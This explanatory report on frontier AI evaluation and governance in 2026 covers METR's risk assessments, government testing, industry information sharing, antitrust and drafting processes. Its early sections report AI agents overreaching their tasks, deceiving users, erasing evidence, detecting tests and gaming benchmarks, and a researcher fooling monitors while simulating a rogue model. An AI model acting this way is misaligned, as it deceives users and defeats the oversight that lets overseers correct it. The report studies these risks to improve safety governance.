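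Comparisons between models are easier to trust if one team tests them all in the same way, so the finding that Kimi K3 trailed its American rivals may be more reliable than any single score. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, its members were still working on best practice and a list of open questions. A country that wanted to restrict models above a certain score would therefore have to specify the test in detail, and could not simply adopt another country's result.

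### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered February and March and assessed whole companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used, monitored and controlled them. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* calls the report probably the first assessment of its kind.

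The central question was whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's summary, the work covered whether agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It also used information from the companies about what their agents did at work. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, for example, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents were much weaker at tasks that required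 strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

METR looked for evidence of motive in what agents had already done. It documented 44 incidents in which agents had cheated, overreached or otherwise misbehaved, as *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports. The incidents came from companies' public documents, private reports to METR and METR's own tests. METR placed each one on two scales:

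- Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking out of a closed environment or using resources it was not supposed to have.
- Deceptiveness is how much it did to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

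The 44 incidents show that similar behaviour occurred in different settings, which was difficult to see when each company had only its own cases. They cannot show how often agents misbehave, because companies did not know about every incident and METR did not compare the incidents with a full count of uneventful runs.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the safeguards by playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. The best models still had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to do what the researcher had done. This conclusion depends on models continuing to reason in text that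 monitors can read.

METR reached three conclusions about the four companies:

1. Their agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment.
2. Agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.
3. More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

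The attack on Hugging Face two months later showed that this reassurance was incomplete. Agents may be unable to hide from an active investigation, but somebody has to start one, and OpenAI let its tests continue despite the early warnings. The attack did not exactly match the scenario METR had described, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself. METR's report also could not have covered the message boards, which appeared after the period it examined.

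METR thinks periodically assessing whole companies is much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. The events of July support this, because a test just before release would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report, which is 186 pages long and covers February to July. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

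In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this rating for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

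A low risk rating that depends on limited capabilities may not last long, because capabilities keep growing. They are also becoming harder to measure. METR could not establish an upper limit for Mythos 5 with its 38 tasks. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models now do too well for the scores to reveal much. Evaluators are therefore losing the ability to check the main reason for thinking the risk was low.

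METR then had far more access when it studied automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a capability level the company had chosen as a sign of approaching danger.

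A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its general conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what it meant.

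For the October review, METR saw only the internal report, and Anthropic removed nothing from what METR wrote. In November, greater access gave METR a much better understanding, but readers could not see most of its best evidence, so the public had to rely more on its judgement.

A review can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, then updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR published both versions with an appendix on the differences.

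### Testing and government power in the United States

METR can publish a worrying result, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The US government has more power. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

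By early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). This makes the framework hard to learn from. If developers don't know which results would lead the government to intervene, they cannot look for the same problems earlier. Outside researchers cannot tell whether the tests are any good or whether officials treat similar models alike.

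The early access is also too short for some of the most important questions. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which measured whether AI helped novices with biology, took eight weeks, not counting preparation or analysis, so nobody could repeat it within 30 days. A government can run automated hacking tests in that time, so it may learn much more about the risks that are quick to measure than about others.

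The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that a government can act without waiting for new legislation. If officials had discovered an urgent danger, a delay of months could have been disastrous. That risk is a reason to give governments an emergency power, but officials could still explain their decision after the emergency.

### Secret results

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. In December 2025, it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report. The UK government says in a factsheet that the report should improve public understanding and give government, industry and researchers a shared evidence base.

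Secret test results can still be useful. A developer can fix a weakness that AISI reports privately, and a security agency can prepare for attacks that a new model makes easier. But a hospital regulator, or another country deciding whether to allow a product, cannot act on results it never sees. Outside researchers also cannot find mistakes in a secret test, so an institute may keep using a flawed one.

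Evaluators have good reasons to keep some details secret. A full account of how a model helped with a biological task could serve as instructions for an attacker. A published jailbreak would work until the developer blocked it. Test questions lose their value once developers' training data includes them, because a model may then reproduce memorized answers. Companies may also show an evaluator more if they trust it to protect their trade secrets.

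These reasons apply only to particular details of what an evaluator learns. An institute can usually publish which version of a model it tested, how much time it had, how many attempts it allowed and how confident it is, without giving anyone instructions for causing harm. It can also share more detailed results with other regulators that need them and can protect them. METR's redaction statements, like the one in its OpenAI investigation, at least let readers know how much they are taking on trust.

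Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. One reason is that scientists outside the companies have different incentives, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from fast progress. They can also judge the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator.

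Cotra accepts that evaluators must redact some material to protect companies' intellectual property and that outsiders will have to trust them not to lie. Even her team's report on the attack omitted its prompts and code. But publication would be most valuable on questions where researchers disagree about how to interpret the evidence, and METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about those questions in November.

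### Can a company choose its own inspectors?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for others.

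Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Some relationships of this kind would require a financial auditor to withdraw from a job.

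METR accepts free use of companies' models for its evaluations but no payment, as it did in the OpenAI investigation. Of the fifteen model evaluation reports listed on its website, twelve involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which METR says it could study without asking. An evaluator that lost the cooperation of the main American companies would therefore lose much of its work.

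Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A bank cannot send its supervisors home because it dislikes their findings, and Anthropic's promise gives METR no comparable protection. But METR's record suggests that voluntary access has some value. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's monitoring and risk report, and its request for transcripts helped to uncover a break-in. A government inspector with full legal powers but little technical knowledge might have found less. A law could give evaluators a right to return even if the company objected, but it would also need to provide enough qualified people. Six people can't examine everything a large AI company does, and governments pay far less than the AI companies competing for the same experts.

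There is also no agreed standard for what counts as safe. Cotra warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make claims precise enough to check and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark because it learned in training to game the benchmark. Cotra therefore wants investigators to spend their time producing new evidence instead of certifying what companies say.

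The US government's timetable illustrates her concern. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement carries out a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts on time will work without them for the first month.

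Auditors can check many things before researchers agree on what makes a model safe. They can compare a company's conduct with its promises, and see whether its monitors cover every system it says they cover. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. The gap was in an area covering known chemical and biological threats, and the company had not noticed it earlier. An auditor who regularly tested the classifiers might have found it within weeks.

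## Do competing companies share what they know about risks?

Anthropic's competitors could read in a published report about the eleven-month gap in its classifiers and check their own software for the same fault. A company can also warn its rivals privately, and much sooner. Information sharing means exchanging safety knowledge continually, without waiting for a particular event. It is the obvious remedy when several companies each know part of what there is to know about a risk, though they don't always have a reason to take part.

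Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each discover a fault that the other's models also have. With invented numbers, a warning saves the company that receives it $10 million on average. Sending one costs $4 million on average, because the news may leak and hurt the sender's reputation, help a rival catch up, or become evidence in a lawsuit. Company A's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, is:

| | B warns A | B stays silent |
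|---|---|---|
| A warns B | +6 | −4 |
| A stays silent | +10 | 0 |

Company A is $4 million better off staying silent whatever Company B does, and B faces the same choice. If both follow their own interest, they stay silent and gain nothing, although each would have gained $6 million if both had shared what they knew.

Companies that face this choice repeatedly can do better, because A can stop sending warnings if B never sends any. But A can't see the warnings B withheld. If B sends none for a year, it may have found nothing.

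The incentives change if an accident at one company also damages the other. Suppose that, without a warning, B has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost A $60 million through lost customers and hasty new rules. By warning B, A avoids an average loss of $6 million, which is more than the $4 million the warning costs it. A gains by sending the warning even if B never returns the favour.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to hurt the whole industry's reputation. The effect is not certain, since customers may just move from the disgraced company to its rivals. Fear of shared disgrace also gives companies a reason to warn one another, but not to tell the public.

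### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in a reactor from the same manufacturer at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody had passed on the lesson from Ohio. The operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

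Little radiation escaped in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but the whole industry suffered. American utilities had already been cancelling reactors, and after the accident none ordered a new one for nearly thirty years. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because every operator's future depended on the worst-run plant.

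About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant to watch people work. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. INPO grades the plant and tells the industry's chief executives the results in private, so an executive whose plant did badly has to face the others. It also collects reports of unusual events, works out which ones matter and sends the lessons to every operator.

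Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' mutual insurer, requires its members to belong to INPO and takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. Because it is a mutual, the operators pay for one another's accidents. INPO keeps its plant reports from the public so that staff will speak frankly.

A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backs all of this up. It has its own inspectors at every plant and can shut a plant down. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator acted.

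| | Nuclear power in the United States | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review by peers | Regular visits to every plant | One published exchange of tests between two companies |
| Shared warnings | All operators | Six companies, within three categories |
| Insurance | A mutual insurer that uses INPO's grades | No equivalent |
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator | Inspectors on site, with power to close a plant | No US agency with inspectors on site; the EU can order a model off its market |

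AI companies have therefore copied INPO's confidentiality but little of what makes INPO effective. Outside evaluators such as METR do some of the work of peer review, but only at companies that invite them.

Trout suggests a law requiring major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, designed to encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. He doubts that this will happen unless governments intervene. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but says it did not fund the research.

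Nuclear operators also had less to lose by sharing. In 1979 most American utilities had a regional monopoly, so a company in Ohio could help one in Pennsylvania without losing customers to it. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, so they need stronger outside pressure to share than the utilities did, but they currently face less.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The nearest thing to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers set up in 2023 and fund. In March 2025 its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

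The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what the agreement covers:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might try and how.
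- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits what a company may do with a rival's information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security, such as testing models, planning for incidents and detecting attackers. A company that receives a list of jailbreaks can train its own model to resist them, but it may not use the list to improve its products in other ways. These limits should make sharing less of a disadvantage for the sender. They would be more effective if the Forum explained how anyone could detect a breach.

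In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026), the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the first year of their information-sharing agreement. The Forum said it had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions in biology and hacking that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

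Outsiders cannot judge this because the Forum has not published how many warnings its members sent, whether all six sent any, how quickly the recipients acted, or any worked example. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted that very few details about how the sharing works were public, and later accounts add only a little. The Forum could publish a yearly count of warnings in each category without helping an attacker.

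The Frontier Model Forum's founding mandate includes sharing information with governments. In May 2026, more than a year after the agreement, it was still exploring how to do so, and its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists no update since then. Its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including one to CAISI. He urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

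In a brief published on 12 May 2026, the Forum argues that near misses and early warning signs generally belong in voluntary channels of this kind, because many will not be serious enough for mandatory reports. On the same day, an OpenAI agent left the note that grew into the message boards behind the Hugging Face attack.

It is unclear whether the agreement covered that note. The third category mentions autonomy, but the categories mostly concern what people do to models and what models can do. An agent that ignores the limits of its task shows a tendency more than an ability. Nothing public shows that OpenAI warned the other members before July, and an agreement to share information does not help if a warning never leaves the company that has it.

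### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company gave the other access through its API and relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the tests.

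OpenAI found that the Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in a test designed to provoke false answers. OpenAI's own models refused far fewer but made up more answers. The Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when those instructions conflicted with a user's request, but they generally resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models in most of its tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying because they were more willing to help simulated users with tasks such as making drugs or planning an attack. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree. Some, including Anthropic's Opus 4, eventually went along with users who seemed delusional.

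The exercise gave both companies results from tests they had not designed, which is valuable because a company's own tests tend to miss what the company itself overlooks. It was less useful for comparing the models, because each company had built its tests around its own models and knew much better how to get good performance from them. A lower score for the rival's model could therefore partly reflect how it was tested.

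The exercise left out every other developer, as well as unreleased models, for which a warning would have been most useful. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have feared attention from competition authorities. Commercial secrecy is at least as likely an explanation. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products.

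### Early access to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to its bug-finding model Mythos through Project Glasswing. This was a different kind of sharing, because the company shared the dangerous tool itself. Recipients included its competitors Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for trusted security specialists, in February.

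The flaws that Mythos finds are valuable. Edesess notes that one unknown flaw that lets a hacker take over a phone can sell for millions of dollars. He asks whether it was unfair to deny Mythos to companies outside the chosen group, and thinks some existing rules would suggest it was. He also doubts that anyone could have written a regulation in advance defining which companies to trust.

The choice of recipients matters for safety as well as fairness. Meserole expects AI-assisted hacking to hit small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government especially hard, because their defences are weak and their software is often out of date. If a large supplier repaired a product used by a small water company outside the programme, the company would benefit only after installing the repair. Attackers can study a published repair to find the original flaw, so a customer that is slow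 to install it may be in more danger than before. Giving thousands of small operators access to the model would have greatly increased the risk of a leak, and many of them lack the staff to use it. Help with installing repairs quickly would serve them better.

Meserole also told Congress that Mythos should not have surprised anyone. Early in 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later reached 93%. Officials who were caught off guard therefore lacked knowledge that others had already published. But they could not have used a forecast of a test score to predict which flaws Mythos would find.

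### The antitrust obstacle

Companies often cite antitrust law as a reason to be cautious about sharing what they know about risks. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

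Telling a rival about a jailbreak does not restrict what anyone sells, but an agreement to pause development limits output. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure, but admits that it could look like a clear violation of antitrust law. Even companies with a good defence may avoid cooperating, because lawsuits are expensive and a successful plaintiff can usually recover three times the damage. In December 2024 the US authorities withdrew their guidelines on safe forms of cooperation between competitors.

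Felstead describes several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Amend the law on joint research | The law already guarantees the rule of reason and limits damages for qualifying projects, but excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could allow temporary restrictions linked to a specific danger. |
| Extend the 2015 law on cybersecurity information | That law exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats. Congress could cover other frontier AI risks. |
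| Issue new guidelines | The authorities could describe safety research that they would not normally challenge. |
| Review individual plans | Companies could ask the Department of Justice about a particular project before starting it. |

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay that called for companies to slow development together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies six days later. The subscribers argue that the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety.

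Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he is not hostile to all cooperation. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

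An exemption could protect companies that collude. For example, the largest companies might agree that every new model needs six months of extra tests. They could keep selling their old models in the meantime without fear that a rival would overtake them, and a small competitor might be unable to afford the tests. The tests might still make the models safer, so outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

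Companies have made such arguments before. An American engineers' association once banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert cited the case as a reason officials should not trade competition against safety. Most contributors opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities.

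Guidance seems the better choice for sharing warnings. The Forum's members have exchanged them since 2025 under existing law, and Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The authorities could confirm that companies may exchange details of vulnerabilities, test results and accounts of near misses, as long as they leave out prices, customers and release dates. A joint slowdown needs far more scrutiny. If one became necessary, a government order would be safer than a private agreement, because courts and voters could challenge the order.

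### Should regulators hear what companies tell each other?

The Frontier Model Forum warns governments not to let information sharing accidentally trigger reporting duties. If a company risks having to file a report each time it tells its rivals something, it will "rationally limit" what it tells them. The worry is reasonable, because a warning to competitors is written proof of what the company knew and when. Recipients also take a risk, since they can't plead ignorance after reading the warning.

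But without some link to government, the six members could pool what they know about a danger and still keep it from regulators for months. Customers and smaller developers would also remain exposed to a fault that the members had already fixed in their own models.

The nuclear industry shows that private sharing and mandatory reporting can coexist. Operators must report certain events to their regulator, the NRC, whether or not they have told INPO. INPO also gave the NRC copies of its own event reports, on condition that they stay confidential. When a campaign group sued to see those reports, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them.

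Lawmakers could write the same rule for AI, so that telling the Forum about an event would not change whether a company has to report it. They could also arrange for CAISI to receive the Forum's warnings in confidence and bar the government from using them to impose penalties. Meserole has asked for clarity about when information that companies volunteer to the government could become public, and such a law could settle that too. Members might still share somewhat less. Governments cannot tell how much less, because the Forum has not published how much its members share now.

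Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a stronger private body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Meta and many developers of open models will probably not join in the first round, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, and some people in the industry fear the body will make it harder for them to compete.

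The companies modeled the new body on FINRA, which regulates American brokers on the industry's behalf. But FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but the plan stalled inside the Trump administration, so they are going ahead without that oversight. Nobody has yet said what the new body could do to a member that hid an incident.

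## What have panels and open drafting processes produced?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing their Standards Authority for Frontier AI mostly by themselves, while other efforts also involve governments, scientists and campaigners. The two biggest are the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the research, and the EU's code of practice, which tells developers how they can meet their duties under the AI Act. The United States, China and the United Nations have also set up their own bodies.

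| Body | Who takes part | What it can see | Who settles disagreements | Must any authority respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, including advisers nominated by 29 countries | Published research and reviewers' comments | The chair | No |
| EU code of practice | Nearly 1,000 participants, led by 13 independent experts | Written comments, and what developers choose to say in workshops | The 13 experts | Yes: the European Commission and member states had to assess the final text |
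| US AI Safety Institute Consortium | Over 200 companies, universities and non-profits | What members contribute | The institute | No |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Universities and state-backed research centres | Its members' own research | Unclear | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Published research and companies' disclosures | The members, by broad consensus | No |

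### How the International AI Safety Report is written

After the 2023 summit on AI safety, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a permanent international host.

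More than 30 people write the report from existing research. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies and the advisers. The advisers come from national governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries). For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list 18 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept.

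The founding rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), prohibit policy recommendations and let Bengio make the final decision on the content. He must first seek consensus among the advisers. An adviser who still disagrees with the near-final text can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The writers also disagree, but the rules do not give them the same option. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who took opposite sides in the argument about how much evidence governments need, both helped write the 2026 edition. So did Sayash Kapoor, and Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson were senior advisers. A claim accepted by such a mixed group is unlikely to be one side's opinion, but readers cannot tell which passages the group argued over or who conceded.

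Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from the 2026 edition to focus on risks from the most capable models, partly because the new UN panel would cover the wider subject. They also added scenarios and forecasts based on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

The United States is missing from the later list of advisers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists Saif Khan of the Commerce Department as the US nominee for the first edition. The American companies still reviewed the 2026 text, so the writers kept the developers' comments but lost an official in Washington with a personal stake in the result.

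The first edition was out of date before it was published. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and that month OpenAI announced early results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought was out of reach. He added a note asking readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the team wrote its risk assessments.

In October 2025 the team began publishing shorter updates. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no annual report could keep up with the field. According to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the first update covered new capabilities and included the finding that models can detect a test and change their answers. A second, on how developers manage risks, followed in November. The updates shorten the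 delay, but the writers still have to wait until someone publishes the information.

This reliance on published work also limits what the report can establish. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. For February and March, METR's Frontier Risk Report put the figure at days or weeks for projects where progress was easy to check. The two figures measure different things, and the first uses a stricter standard of reliability. But METR had also been able to test unreleased models, which isn't possible in a literature review.

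### Drafting the EU code of practice

The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms. For example, it requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but does not say exactly how. The code sets out the steps. Following it is an accepted way for a company to show that it obeys the law, though companies that don't follow it must show this by other means.

Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting online on 30 September 2024, including developers, companies that build on others' models, copyright holders, academics and campaigners. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. Bengio chaired one group, and Bommasani was a vice-chair of another. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, collected written comments on each, and delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal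 deadline.

The list of risks changed most visibly. The first draft named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside dangers such as hacking and loss of control. By the third draft, discrimination was on a separate list of risks that companies only had to consider. Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission in March 2025, calling it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" to narrow the law through a code. The final text requires companies to look for risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks, but it specifies only four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation.

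So the critics seem to have won back part of what they had lost, though the timing does not prove that their letter was the reason. Copyright holders did worse. The third draft asked developers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the people who compiled third-party datasets had followed websites' instructions against automated copying, but the final version dropped this request. Developers had complained for months that the drafts went beyond the Act. Copyright holders said afterwards that the drafters had largely ignored their comments.

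Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, complained in April 2025 that developers had privileged access. Developers attended special workshops with the working groups' leaders, while most other participants had large online meetings where they could vote for the questions they wanted answered. If 1,000 people shared a two-hour meeting equally, each could speak for about seven seconds, so groups with no other access had to rely on written comments. A large company can also assign lawyers and engineers to all four working groups, while a small charity may have one person to read every draft.

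The workshops had a legitimate purpose, since developers know best whether a proposed test is possible and what it would cost, and the drafters had no power to demand their records. But developers also gain if the drafters believe a test is impossible. An independent evaluator at the workshops could have challenged a developer's claim that a test was impossible, and published minutes would have let others do so later.

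About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act, but they can choose their own way of documenting their risks, so the AI Office gets less uniform information.

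The code also contains the clearest example of a rule that came out of an open process. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but does not require outside evaluators. Under the code, qualified independent evaluators must also test such a model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company has searched openly for evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while so few qualified evaluators exist. Even so, the drafters turned a general duty into one that should produce evidence from somebody other than the developer.

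### The American consortium and the Chinese association

The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, launched its consortium in February 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic joined, along with universities and non-profits. Members signed a type of research agreement with the government that can keep results confidential for up to five years. They could therefore have pooled data that is not available for the International AI Safety Report.

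The members' working groups were meant to help with guidelines on testing models, managing risks and labelling AI-generated content. It is hard to credit them with a particular finding or rule, partly because the government publishes such guidelines in its name. The members kept their seats under a new administration, but in March 2025 *Wired* reported that they had received new terms that left out AI safety and asked them to work on "reducing ideological bias". Three months later the institute dropped "safety" from its name.

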